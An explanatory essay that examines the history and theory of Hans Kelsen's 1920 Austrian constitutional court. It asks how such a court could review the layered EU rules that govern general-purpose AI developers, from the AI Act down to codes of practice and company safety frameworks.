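# Kelsen's 1920 constitutional court as a model for reviewing AI regulation

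## Constitutional review and the layers of AI regulation

Constitutional review is a court's examination of whether a law conforms to the constitution. A statute passed by a regular parliamentary vote can still conflict with a higher rule, such as a guarantee of free expression or a clause that reserves the subject to the states of a federation. The OECD reports, in a comparative study of constitutions, that 158 of the 193 countries in the United Nations make some formal provision for deciding such conflicts, and that the share of constitutions expressly providing for review by judges rose from 38% in 1951 to 83% in 2011. A few democracies still reject judicial review, including the Netherlands, whose constitution forbids courts to review the constitutionality of acts of parliament.

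In 1920 Austria gave constitutional review to one specialised court, which alone could annul unconstitutional statutes. Hans Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian jurist who taught public law in Vienna, largely designed it. His proposals were also the basis for the courts that Czechoslovakia set up the same year and Spain set up in 1931, and lawyers still call courts of this type "Kelsenian".

### Who reviews a law, and on what occasion

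In *Legal Standards on Constitutional Justice*, the jurist Regina Kiener classifies systems of constitutional review by whether a specialised body reviews laws and whether the review is abstract, tied to concrete cases, or both.

Under centralised review, only one court may annul a statute as unconstitutional. In Austria, for example, a criminal judge who thinks a statute is unconstitutional cannot strike it down, because that power belongs to the Constitutional Court. Under diffuse review, any court may refuse to apply the statute, as a trial judge in the United States may do in an ordinary lawsuit. When an American court does this, the statute stays on the books, but later courts follow the precedent and do not apply it. A Kelsenian court annuls the statute, which ends its validity for everyone.

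Kiener also summarises how the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, compares diffuse and centralised review. Diffuse review lets a person raise a constitutional objection before any judge at any stage of a case, but courts may disagree about the same provision, and an appeal to the highest court is slow and expensive. Centralised review produces one answer but causes friction between the constitutional court and the other courts. A company that sells one AI model throughout a country has an interest in a single answer, although it is also bound by that answer if it loses.

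The other distinction is what starts a case. Abstract review examines a law's text at the request of a public body, with no dispute pending. In France, for example, members of the parliamentary minority can send a law to the Constitutional Council before the president promulgates it. Concrete review arises from a pending case in which the law must be applied. An Italian judge who doubts that the statute governing a lawsuit is constitutional can refer it to the constitutional court. The German and Spanish constitutional courts conduct both kinds of review. Austria's 1920 constitution let public bodies request abstract review, and within a decade Austria had added referrals from ordinary courts.

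Some countries also let a private person challenge a law directly through an individual application. Germany has a broader version, the constitutional complaint, which can challenge any act of a German public authority. These complaints make up more than 95% of the proceedings in Germany's constitutional court.

According to the OECD, a century of experience has shown relatively small practical differences between specialised and generalist courts, although scholars once thought the choice consequential. That judgement concerns whole legal systems over decades, but for a law that binds only a handful of companies, the rule on who may start a case can decide whether a court ever reviews it.

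### One duty, five layers

A constitutional court reviews laws, but much of what governs AI developers is not law in that sense. The rules come in layers, and each layer adds detail to the one above.

| Layer | National form | EU form | Who writes the EU form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest law | Constitution | Treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights | The member states |
| Legislation | Statute | Regulation, such as the AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
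| Executive rules | Ordinance | Implementing act | European Commission |
| Technical detail | Technical standard | Harmonised standard or code of practice | Standards bodies, or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Company rules | Safety framework | Safety framework | The developer |

The EU, for example, requires the most capable general-purpose AI models to be assessed for serious risks. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own systems.

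The treaties contain no such duty, but they give the EU power to legislate and set some limits on its use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers harmonising national rules in the internal market. The Charter's limits include every person's right to see the file that an EU authority holds on them. This layer rarely changes, because an ordinary treaty change needs ratification by every member state. The last general revision took effect in 2009.

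The duty first appears in the AI Act, a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A systemic risk is specific to the most powerful models, can spread at scale, and can have a significant impact on the EU market, for instance through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must also run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 does not list specific tests or set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

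Legislation of this kind takes years to make but can be amended in months. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's package for the first amendment to 19 November 2025 and the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later.

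One layer down, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how officials check compliance with the duty, without changing the duty itself. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, to its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. These may be the most intrusive rules for developers at any layer, and the Commission wrote them without a vote in Parliament. The law firm CMS (2026) noted that the draft was open for public comment from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The Commission adopted the regulation on 20 July, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date it took effect, five months after the draft was published.

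Technical detail is set out in harmonised standards and codes of practice, which have different legal weight. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed the standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving compliance. A code of practice carries no such presumption, but developers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Those who follow neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

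No harmonised standard yet covers the duty to assess systemic risks. The only one in force under the AI Act concerns quality management for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first of its kind. Its history shows that lower layers do not always move faster. The Commission asked for AI standards in 2023. By October 2025 the work was so late that the standards bodies decided to skip their formal vote where the preceding consultation went well, a step that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described as exceptional and temporary. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records adoption on 12 July 2026 and legal effect from 14 October. The standard therefore took about three years, several times as long as amending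 the Act itself, and the European Parliament and Council gave late standards as one reason for the amendment. Standards for general-purpose models may take even longer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the existing code first, which could delay them until at least 2030.

That code supplies most of the duty's content. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The safety chapter took about nine months. It turns the one-line duty into a repeated process (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The developer identifies the systemic risks its model could pose, analyses each with evaluations and risk modelling, and determines whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards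 and starts again. It must complete this process before it puts the model on the market, and run lighter tests throughout the model's life. The Commission has said that its AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

Even the code does not set the decisive number. Developers who sign it undertake to write their own safety framework, which sets the tiers of risk, the criteria for accepting a risk and the safeguards that each tier triggers. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a specimen for an imaginary developer, with placeholder sections for a real company to fill in. A developer can rewrite its framework at any time, but under the code it must reassess the document at least every 12 months, keep a log of changes and send each new version to the AI Office within five business days.

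At the lowest layer, then, a private company sets the threshold that gives a public duty its practical meaning. The layers above still constrain the company, since its framework must be at least state of the art and the AI Office can judge it inadequate. But a court with power over statutes and ordinances would find little in those texts about what the developer actually does. Article 56 of the AI Act, in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, offers a partial remedy. The Commission may approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU, which would attach the code to a kind of instrument that courts are used to reviewing.

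### Three kinds of complaint

A single article of an AI law can prompt three different complaints. If the article requires a risk assessment, a developer may complain that the requirement is too restrictive, a citizens' group may complain that it protects people too little, and a regulator or customer may complain that another developer has broken the law by not carrying out the assessment.

Constitutional review suits the complaint about excessive restriction because it always examines something a public authority did. According to the OECD, ordinary law comes from the public powers and applies to the people, whereas constitutional law constrains the public powers themselves. Annulment is also a suitable remedy. If a court found that compulsory access to model weights violated a constitutional protection of business secrets, annulling the rule would give the developer everything it had asked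 for.

Where only public bodies can request constitutional review, a developer has to persuade a government or a group of legislators to request it. International law is of little help. Kiener notes that the European Court of Human Rights has never interpreted the right to an effective remedy as a right to challenge a statute as such. In their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties. Such a small group may lobby well, but it has few votes to offer politicians.

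Kelsen's model is poorly suited to the complaint that a law protects the public too little. He called a constitutional court a "negative legislator", a body that can remove general rules but cannot write them. If parliament never required risk assessments, the court has nothing to remove, and if parliament required weak ones, annulling the requirement leaves the public with none. A court can still help where the weakness lies in a separate clause, such as an exemption, because striking it out extends the duty to those who had been exempt. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which postponed several duties on high-risk systems, is a less certain example, because annulling the postponement would help the public only if the earlier dates then applied again.

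Some later systems go further than this. In Spain and Mexico, private persons can bring constitutional complaints against a public authority's omissions as well as its acts, provided that the omission infringes a fundamental right. This does not empower the court to draft AI statutes, and rules on who may complain can limit its reach further. In Germany, the violation must affect the complainant "individually, presently and directly", a requirement that does not easily fit a systemic risk, which threatens a whole society and may never materialise.

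Regulators handle complaints that a developer has broken the law, and ordinary courts hear appeals from regulators and lawsuits between private parties. Such complaints do not call for constitutional review, because the rule may be valid and the wrongdoer is a private company. In the EU, the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher (Quartz, 2026). Enforcement starts a year later for models that were already on the market when the duties began in August 2025. Under the Commission's procedural rules, a developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

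In such a case, a developer facing a fine may admit that it broke the rule but argue that the rule is unconstitutional, which turns a dispute about conduct into a dispute about the law. Concrete review allows that question to go from the case to the constitutional court, which is impossible in a system with only abstract review.

Nobody appears to have proposed in print that a country copy Austria's 1920 court for AI law, so the analysis below doesn't describe an existing debate. The question is how far a court of that design, with the sole power to annul unconstitutional statutes, could check AI laws and the duties they place on developers.

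## The court Austria created in 1920

Austria's Constitutional Court began as an arbiter between the federal government and the Länder, the constituent states, and its rules on access reflected that role. Each side could ask the court to annul the other's statutes, but citizens, companies and parliamentary minorities could not request annulment. The court could also examine a statute on its own initiative if a case before it depended on that statute. Kelsen secured this power in the last days of drafting, and in 1920 it was the only way a private person's case could lead to the annulment of a statute.

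### From the Imperial Court to the constitution of 1920

Imperial Austria's 1867 constitution required a two-thirds majority in both houses for amendments, but the courts had no power to review statutes. Olechowski (2020) explains in *Die Anfänge der europäischen Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit* that a simple majority could therefore override the constitution. When deputies objected that a bill needed a two-thirds majority, the president of the chamber, who was elected by simple majority, decided the question. In 1885 the jurist Georg Jellinek called for a constitutional court to settle such disputes, arguing that a parliament exceeded its powers if it passed by simple majority a bill that required two-thirds.

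Austria already had a court for disputes over powers, the Reichsgericht, or Imperial Court. It dated from 1869 and also heard citizens' complaints that an authority had violated their constitutional rights. It could not annul the decisions it condemned, although the legal historian Andrzej Dziadzio finds that its reputation for impartiality gave its judgments real influence on officials. It also could not review whether the statute authorising a decision was constitutional. In 1883 a newspaper publisher complained that the authorities had violated the constitutional freedom of the press by stopping newsagents from selling the paper. The court found that the Press Act of 1862 permitted the ban, and did not examine whether the act was constitutional.

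The republic needed a court for a different reason, which was to police the division of powers in a federation. Karl Renner, its first chancellor, had proposed both the federation and the court during the First World War. In late 1918 he asked Kelsen to draft a law transferring the Imperial Court's powers to a republican court, and the law passed on 25 January 1919. *Powstanie i upadek trybunału konstytucyjnego w Austrii (1919–1933)* (Dunaj, 2025) describes how two further laws soon strengthened the new court. From March, the central government had 14 days to challenge a Land bill before promulgation, and the court had a month to decide. From April, the court had the power to annul. Historians disagree on whether the government ever used its right to challenge bills. Olechowski counts two cases but calls the sources very thin, while Dunaj finds none.

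The March law gave the Länder no equivalent right to challenge central legislation. Stephan Falser, a jurist from Tyrol, included mutual rights of challenge in a draft constitution of October 1919. Hinghofer-Szalkay writes in *The Austrian Constitutional Court* that the federal side wanted a right to challenge Land statutes and eventually accepted that the Länder should have the same right against federal ones. The parliamentary committee on the constitution described the court as the "clip" that would hold the federal state together. Protecting individual rights, which now accounts for most of the court's work, played little part in these negotiations.

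Kelsen's share in the result was large but limited. *Hans Kelsen und die Bundesverfassung* (Olechowski, 2022) describes him as the constitution's architect, an expert without a political mandate who turned politicians' wishes into legal text. He wrote six drafts between May and October 1919, one of which became the basis for the final constitution. His first draft gave federal law priority over Land law and let the federal government challenge Land statutes that conflicted with it. The politicians gave federal and Land law equal rank instead.

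It was Kelsen's idea to let the court review statutes on its own initiative. On 31 August 1920 he proposed to the drafting subcommittee that this power cover any statute. The deputies thought this went too far, since the court could then have examined every statute whenever it liked. At the subcommittee's last sitting, on 23 September, Kelsen proposed limiting the power to statutes the court needed to decide another case, and the deputies accepted. The National Assembly adopted the constitution on 1 October, and it took effect on 10 November.

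Czechoslovakia adopted its constitutional charter on 29 February 1920, seven months before Austria adopted its own. *Constitutional court of the Czechoslovak republic and its fortunes in years 1920-1948* (Langášek, 2011) identifies the Czechoslovak charter as the first to provide for such a court. Relying on research by the historian Jana Osterkamp, Olechowski names Jiří Hoetzel, a firm opponent of Kelsen, as the main author of the Czechoslovak rules. Olechowski therefore rejects the widespread view that the Czechoslovak court also traces back to Kelsen. *Jana Osterkamp* (Hazdra, 2010), a review of Osterkamp's book, notes that the court opened a year after the charter with seven judges. The president appointed three, and the country's two highest courts supplied two each.

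The Czechoslovak court did almost nothing. Its only task was to review statutes, and the few public bodies that could request a review had little interest in doing so. It annulled one statute in 1939, after years of proceedings, when Czechoslovakia no longer existed. *Die Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit in Österreich* therefore describes the Austrian court as the only functioning constitutional court in Europe between 1920 and 1933. A monopoly on annulling statutes was evidently not enough to make a court effective without a supply of cases.

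### Who could bring a rule before the court

The *Bundes-Verfassungsgesetz* (1920), the federal constitution adopted by the National Assembly, deals with the court in Articles 137 to 148. The court's monopoly on reviewing statutes begins with Article 89, which barred other courts from examining the validity of duly published statutes. A judge on another court could check whether a statute had been properly published, but if it had been, the judge had to apply it even if it seemed unconstitutional.

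By contrast, a court that doubted the legality of an ordinance, a general rule issued by an administrative authority, had to suspend its case and ask the Constitutional Court to annul the ordinance. According to Kelsen's *Judicial Review of Legislation* (1942), courts had been free to judge the legality of ordinances themselves before 1920. The new constitution thus moved this power from ordinary judges to the Constitutional Court, which also received a power those judges had never had.

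Kelsen centralised the review of statutes because Austrian courts did not have to follow precedent. The Supreme Court's view of whether a statute was constitutional did not bind lower courts, or even the Supreme Court in its next case, and administrative authorities had to apply the statute even if the courts considered it unconstitutional. If every court could have reviewed statutes, as in the United States, they would have reached contradictory conclusions, and Austria would have had no reliable way to reconcile them.

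Articles 139 and 140 provided the following routes to review in 1920:

| Rule | Government that could apply | Referral by another court | Constitutional Court's own motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Any Land government | No | Only if the court needed the statute for a decision |
| Land statute | Federal government | No | Only if the court needed the statute for a decision |
| Federal ordinance | Any Land government | Yes, by any court that had to apply it | Only if the court needed the ordinance for a decision |
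| Land ordinance | Federal government | Yes, by any court that had to apply it | Only if the court needed the ordinance for a decision |

Under Article 140, a government could challenge a statute at any time, without a pending case or any injury to itself. It only had to notify the government on the other side at once. It could allege any violation of the constitution, including violations of the individual rights of 1867, to which Article 149 gave constitutional rank. A single Land government could challenge a federal statute, so an opposition party that governed just one Land could bring a case.

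The federal government could not challenge federal statutes, and a Land government could not challenge the statutes of any Land, including its own. Kelsen considered a government's right to challenge its own statutes superfluous. He argued that a federal statute could not take effect without the federal executive's cooperation, and that the executive had to refuse to promulgate a bill it thought unconstitutional. This is a weak safeguard in a parliamentary system. Under the 1920 constitution, parliament elected the federal government, so ministers would have had to block their own majority's bills.

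The drafters had considered wider access. Kelsen recalled a proposal to let every citizen apply to the court, and another for a public prosecutor who would examine all statutes and submit the doubtful ones. He also mentioned letting an outvoted parliamentary minority challenge a statute. The constitution included none of these. *Judicial Review of Legislation under the Austrian Constitution of 1920* (Grant, 1934) reports that Austrian jurists feared that letting citizens sue would lead to rash suits and clog the court's docket, although they conceded that it would be the most thorough way to eliminate unlawful acts.

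A private person could prompt a review of a statute only by contesting an official decision based on it. Olechowski illustrates the procedure with the newspaper dispute of 1883. Under the 1920 rules, the publisher would first have exhausted all administrative appeals, then complained to the Constitutional Court under Article 144 that the sales ban violated a constitutional right. If the judges doubted that the Press Act was constitutional, they would have suspended the complaint, ruled on the act in separate proceedings, and then returned to the complaint. The publisher could suggest this review but, as Kelsen stressed, had no right to demand it.

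Article 144 covered only the decisions of administrative authorities. If a criminal court had fined a publisher under a statute in 1920, the publisher could not have reached the Constitutional Court, because the criminal judge could not refer the statute to it. A 1929 amendment narrowed this gap by letting the Supreme Court and the Administrative Court refer statutes. Under the 1920 rules, an AI developer fined by a regulator could hope for a review of the statute, but one fined by an ordinary court could not.

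Ordinances were easier to challenge than statutes because any court could refer one in any kind of case. Kelsen thought reviewing ordinances was even more important than reviewing statutes, since administrative authorities were more likely than parliament to exceed their powers. Under Article 139, the constitutional court tested whether an ordinance was lawful, normally by comparing it with the statute it implemented. Kelsen called a breach of that statute an indirect violation of the constitution, because the constitution required ordinances to comply with statutes. Under a system like Austria's, a judge who doubted that an implementing act was lawful, such as the Commission's rules on access to models, would have to refer it, but could not question the AI Act itself and would have to apply it.

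Unlike its Czechoslovak counterpart, the Austrian court had plenty of other work. It heard complaints about rights, claims against public bodies that ordinary courts could not hear (Article 137), conflicts over jurisdiction (Article 138), disputed elections (Article 141) and charges against ministers and other senior officials (Article 142). If the decision in any of these cases depended on a doubtful statute or ordinance, Kelsen's late addition let the judges examine its validity.

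### What annulment did

When the court annulled a statute, the federal chancellor or the Land governor had to publish the annulment without delay, and it took effect on the day of publication unless the court set a later date. The 1920 text limited this postponement to six months, as Dunaj also records, and allowed none for ordinances. The amendment of 1929 doubled the limit to one year. Kelsen's 1942 article gives the one-year figure because he was describing the constitution as it stood in 1930.

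Postponement gave the legislature time to pass a valid replacement. Six months would be tight for a modern AI law, since even the EU's quick 2026 amendment to the AI Act took longer. If parliament missed the deadline, the statute would lapse and leave a gap.

Annulling a statute could leave a wider gap in the law than the court intended. Kelsen gave the example of a statute that banned certain radio sets and replaced an older ban with milder penalties. If a court annulled the new statute, the old one would not automatically return, and anyone could make and sell the radios. Reviving the older law required an express rule in the constitution, and Austria had none until 1929. Under the 1920 text, annulling a law that postponed or weakened existing AI duties would not by itself have restored the stricter duties it replaced.

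The 1920 wording did not expressly allow the court to annul a single clause. It referred only to annulling "a statute", and a 1925 amendment added "or a particular part of one". Kelsen's later account, in which the court could strike out a provision if it was separable from the rest, fits the amended text. The power to annul only part of a statute matters a great deal when a long statute has one defective article.

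Annulment normally applied only to the future. In Grant's example, a statute takes effect in March and its annulment in July, and the authorities still apply the statute to events in May. Kelsen justified this by the respect due to parliament, which also had authority to interpret the constitution. Until the court decided otherwise, parliament's view that its statute was valid had to prevail.

Kelsen contrasted this with American practice. After Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which regulated the owners of power companies, many of the companies ignored it while they challenged it in court. The Attorney General told prosecutors not to enforce the Act's criminal provisions until its constitutionality was assured. Kelsen found the resulting uncertainty unsatisfactory. In Austria, a company that believed a statute was unconstitutional still had to obey it until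 an annulment took effect.

According to Kelsen, the one exception was the case that had prompted the review. The annulled statute no longer applied to that case, even though its events came before the annulment. He called this a technical necessity, because judges would have little reason to refer a statute if the answer could not affect the case in front of them. The 1920 articles do not state this exception expressly, and no other court could yet refer a statute. But the exception fits the procedure Olechowski describes, in which the judges returned to the original complaint after annulling the statute and would then usually annul the official decision as well.

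If the court postponed an annulment, the complainant could lose the benefit of it. Kelsen explained that if the court decided the original case before the annulment took effect, it had to apply the statute it had just found unconstitutional. A complainant could therefore persuade the court that a statute was unconstitutional and still lose the case. When a government brought the challenge, there was no original case, and the annulment applied only to the future.

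### How parliament chose the judges

Under Article 147, the two chambers of parliament elected the judges for life. The Nationalrat, the directly elected lower house, chose the president, the vice-president and half of the other members. The Bundesrat, which represented the Länder, chose the other half. Each chamber also chose half of the substitute members. Hinghofer-Szalkay describes this as close to full parity between the chambers.

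Kelsen argued that parliament should elect the court's members because annulling statutes was a legislative function. The court also reviewed ordinances issued by ministers, so he thought it needed to be independent of the government, and its members should not owe their appointments to the executive as ordinary judges did.

These arguments address the court's independence from ministers, but not from political parties. The Nationalversammlung did not fix the number of judges, require a special majority to elect them, demand legal qualifications or exclude serving politicians. A 1925 amendment barred members of the federal and Land governments and limited the number of legislators on the bench. A 1929 amendment replaced parliamentary election with appointment by the federal president, largely on the government's proposal. The original text also made no provision for technical expertise, which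 a court reviewing AI law would probably have to get from outside witnesses or advisers.

### How abstract the review was

In *Between the Idea and the Systemic Practice*, Dziadzio argues that constitutional review in interwar Austria was "in principle, concrete", although lawyers often present the Austrian court as the model for abstract review, which needs no pending case. In his account, the republic largely adapted the monarchy's institutions to a federal state rather than creating a new type of court to protect the constitution for its own sake. He credits the idea of abstract review to Jellinek and argues that Kelsen revived it without making it part of the Austrian system.

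Much of the history supports him. The court took over the Imperial Court's complaints about individual rights, and Kelsen's own-motion power let it examine the statutes behind them. The parties could not agree on a new catalogue of rights or a new division of powers, so they kept the monarchy's rules on both. The old division of powers stayed in force until 1925. The deputies also rejected Kelsen's plan of 31 August, the most abstract proposal, which would have let the court open a review of any statute it chose. Nobody could challenge a statute simply on behalf of the public.

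Article 140 is harder to reconcile with Dziadzio's thesis, because it let governments challenge statutes that no pending case involved. His thesis could accommodate disputes between governments over their own powers, but Article 140 did not limit challenges to those, and Article 138 already dealt with conflicts over jurisdiction between the Federation and the Länder. A Land could have attacked a federal press law for violating the freedom of the press, even if the law left the Land's own powers untouched.

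Dziadzio's description fits the court's practice better than the text of the 1920 constitution. Olechowski reports that governments have seldom used their right to challenge each other's laws, and he considers review prompted by cases far more important. His judgement covers the whole period since 1920, so it does not show how the two kinds of review compared in the court's first decade. Still, the 1920 text provided for both, and abstract review took place only if a government asked for it.

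## Kelsen's theory of the court and Carl Schmitt's objection, 1928–1931

Kelsen had been a judge on Austria's constitutional court for several years before he published a general argument for such courts. In 1928 the association of German teachers of public law met in Vienna, where Kelsen and the German jurist Heinrich Triepel gave papers on constitutional review. The legal theorist Lars Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, reports that both favoured a constitutional court, though Triepel much more hesitantly. Kelsen's paper, *The nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, appeared in 1929 and became the classic case for a specialised court.

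Many of his listeners came from Germany, which had no such court. The German Staatsgerichtshof, or state court, settled disputes between the Reich and the German states. According to Górnisiewicz's *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (2021), it was part of the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court, and met only when needed. In 1925 the Reichsgericht had claimed that courts could refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes, which amounted to diffuse review. German jurists were debating whether to adopt the "Austrian solution" instead.

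Kelsen's main opponent was Carl Schmitt, a conservative German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt published an article on the guardian of the constitution in March 1929 and expanded it into a book, *Der Hüter der Verfassung* (1931). Kelsen answered with a critical review the same year. They disagreed about whether judging a statute against the constitution is a judicial task.

### Law made in steps

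A court can check a police order against a statute because the order has to follow the statute. But if "law" means only statutes, a court has no separate law to check the statute itself against. Kelsen traced this problem to the mistaken view that parliament creates the law and everyone else merely carries it out.

Kelsen replaced that view with a theory he adopted from his pupil Adolf Julius Merkl, in which public authorities make law in steps. The constitution determines how parliament passes statutes. A ministry issues ordinances under a statute, a judge or official decides individual cases under both, and other officials enforce the decisions. Kelsen counted even the individual decision as law because it creates a binding rule for the person it addresses.

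Suppose that parliament passes a factory safety act, a minister issues an ordinance on machine guards, and an inspector orders one owner to fence a saw. The minister both applies the act and makes new law for the inspector. Parliament likewise applies the constitution when it makes law for the minister. The room for choice shrinks at each step, so the constitution leaves parliament many more options than the ordinance leaves the inspector. Kelsen regarded this as a difference of degree.

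On this theory, legality means that each step conforms to the one above it. A court that can check an ordinance against a statute can check a statute against the constitution in the same way. Some rules skip a step. An emergency decree, for example, may rest directly on the constitution and replace a statute, so Kelsen wanted the court to review it as it would a statute.

In its narrow sense, a constitution is the rule about who makes statutes and how. States usually make this rule harder to change than a statute, and many give the same protection to a list of rights that limits what statutes may contain. A statute can therefore be unconstitutional because of its content, even if parliament followed the ordinary procedure. But Kelsen pointed out that parliament could remove this defect by passing the statute again as a constitutional amendment. On this view, a court that annuls the statute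 rules only that a simple majority was not enough to pass it.

Kelsen blamed the long neglect of constitutional review on the theory of constitutional monarchy. Its jurists had presented the king as the real lawgiver and parliament as merely assenting, and they treated the royal signature as confirmation that a statute had been properly enacted. This made the king responsible for checking legislation, although his was the power that most needed checking. Many jurists in the new republics still held that promulgation by the head of state sufficiently guaranteed a statute's constitutionality.

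Kelsen concluded that without annulment, a constitution amounts to little more than "a non-binding wish". An unconstitutional statute that nobody can annul remains valid, so the constitution in effect allows parliament to legislate either in the prescribed way or in almost any other. Parliament might impeach the minister who countersigned the statute, but that would punish the minister and leave the statute in force.

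The French legal theorist Michel Troper argues that this conclusion contradicts Kelsen's own theory. Kelsen held that a statute is valid until a competent body annuls it, and that its validity comes from the constitution. In a country without a constitutional court, every statute in force would then conform to the constitution, and there would be no unconstitutional statutes for such a court to annul.

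Vinx's *Kelsen's Argument for Constitutional Review* (2026) answers that Troper uses "constitution" in two senses. Every legal system has highest rules that in practice decide what counts as law. Only some systems also have a document that ordinary legislation cannot change, and politicians may ignore that document if no court enforces it. Kelsen wanted to make the document effective. This defence succeeds, but it makes Kelsen's argument conditional. People who want a written constitution to bind parliament have reason to want a court, but the theory of steps does not show that anyone should want such a constitution.

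### The negative legislator

Opponents of constitutional review appealed to the sovereignty of parliament and the separation of powers. Kelsen dismissed the first objection. He argued that the constitution regulates parliament's work just as statutes regulate the work of courts and officials, so a parliament that claims to be above review is claiming to be above the constitution. He also argued that parliament could not police itself, because legislators see themselves as free creators of law. He called it politically naive to expect them to annul their own statute because another body had found it defective.

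Kelsen took the objection based on the separation of powers more seriously and conceded part of it. Annulling a statute, like passing one, changes the law for everyone, whereas a judgment normally settles one case. A court with this power therefore shares in legislation. Kelsen saw nothing improper in that, since constitutional monarchies had also divided legislative power between two bodies. He argued that the point of dividing power in a democratic republic is to let public bodies control one another, and that a constitutional court serves this purpose.

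Kelsen thought the court had too little freedom to become a second parliament. The constitution prescribes parliament's procedure but limits the content of its statutes only in exceptional cases and in general terms, so parliament, the "positive legislator", can choose almost any policy. The court, as "negative legislator", has to decide whether a statute conforms to the constitution, which largely determines the answer. Kelsen therefore considered the court's work mostly application of law and, in that sense, true adjudication.

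Calling the court a "negative legislator" implies both that it can only remove rules and that the constitution tells it when to remove them. These claims need separate support because the first follows from the power the court receives, while the second depends on how the constitution is worded. Judges who could only annul rules would still have great power if the text let them annul any rule they disliked.

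### Kelsen's advice on designing a court

Kelsen also gave detailed advice on designing such a court, though he said that no single design would suit every constitution. The theory of steps doesn't dictate a design either. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Kelsen's Concept of Constitutional Review Accord in Europe and Asia*, notes that the theory cannot settle, for example, how to appoint the judges. Several of Kelsen's proposals depart from the constitution he had helped to write.

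| Kelsen's advice in 1929 | The constitution of 1920 |
|---|---|
| A small court with legal experts and without legislators or ministers | Lacked: no fixed size, required legal training or bar on politicians |
| Precise constitutional standards and no appeal to "justice" | No express rule; the rights of 1867 were among the standards |
| Review of both statutes and ordinances | Contained |
| No review of general rules that private parties help to make | Contained in effect: the court reviewed only statutes and the ordinances of public authorities |
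| No review of individual administrative decisions | Lacked: Article 144 let people complain about them |
| A possible limit of three to five years for annulment | Lacked: governments could challenge a statute at any time |
| Delayed annulment | Contained for statutes, up to six months |
| Revival of the earlier law | Lacked |
| Challenges between the federation and the Länder, and review on the court's own motion | Contained |
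| Referral of statutes by courts and administrative authorities | Lacked: courts could refer only ordinances |
| Challenges by a parliamentary minority | Lacked |
| An independent constitutional advocate | Lacked |

Kelsen wanted a fairly small court because its judges would mostly interpret legal texts. He could not fully recommend election by parliament alone or appointment by the government alone, and suggested combining them. For instance, the government could name several candidates for each seat and parliament choose among them. Law faculties could propose candidates for some seats, or the court could fill vacancies itself.

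Kelsen didn't expect experts to be free of politics. Where party influence was likely to be strong, he thought it almost better to give the parties some of the seats openly, in proportion to their strength in parliament. The experts in the other seats could then concentrate on the law.

In 1929 Kelsen expressly denied that the legislative function of annulling statutes had any special consequences for choosing the judges, because the constitution left the judges so little freedom. In 1942 he used that function to justify having parliament elect them. He had wanted expert judges even before 1929. Tetzlaff finds this wish in the explanatory report on a draft law to establish the court, which called for judges trained as scholars of constitutional law. Kelsen wanted legal expertise and reserved no seats for other professions.

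Kelsen drew the main boundary of the court's review between general rules and individual decisions. He thought the court should review every act in the form of a statute, even a budget, and also acts that should have taken that form. He mentioned a state parliament that had regulated a matter by unpublished resolution because the constitutional court would have annulled a statute on it. The court should also review ordinances, because annulling an ordinance removes a general rule, just as annulling a statute does.

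Private parties help make some general rules. Kelsen's examples were the tariffs of private railway companies, the articles of joint-stock companies, and collective agreements between employers and workers, all of which needed a minister's permission. He saw many intermediate forms between a ministerial ordinance and a purely private contract, and admitted that any line drawn through them would be more or less arbitrary. He advised limiting review to rules that "exclusively proceed from public institutions", including municipalities.

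This line depends on who made a rule, regardless of the rule's effect. The constitutional court could not annul a railway tariff, even if it bound every passenger in the country and a minister had approved it. The minister's approval would be an individual administrative act, which Kelsen left to the administrative courts. The constitutional court could still review a statute that gave the railway its power to set tariffs, although annulling the statute because of one bad tariff would be a crude remedy.

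Kelsen thought the court's effectiveness depended primarily on who could start a case. He opposed giving everyone the right to challenge any rule, for the same reasons other Austrian jurists gave against citizens' suits.

Kelsen's advice on individual decisions would have closed the route to the constitutional court that private persons had in Austria under Article 144. He wanted the administrative courts to hear such complaints so that they and the constitutional court did not compete. He proposed instead that administrative authorities as well as courts be able to refer both statutes and ordinances to the constitutional court. A party could raise an objection, but it would reach that court only if the judge hearing the case agreed.

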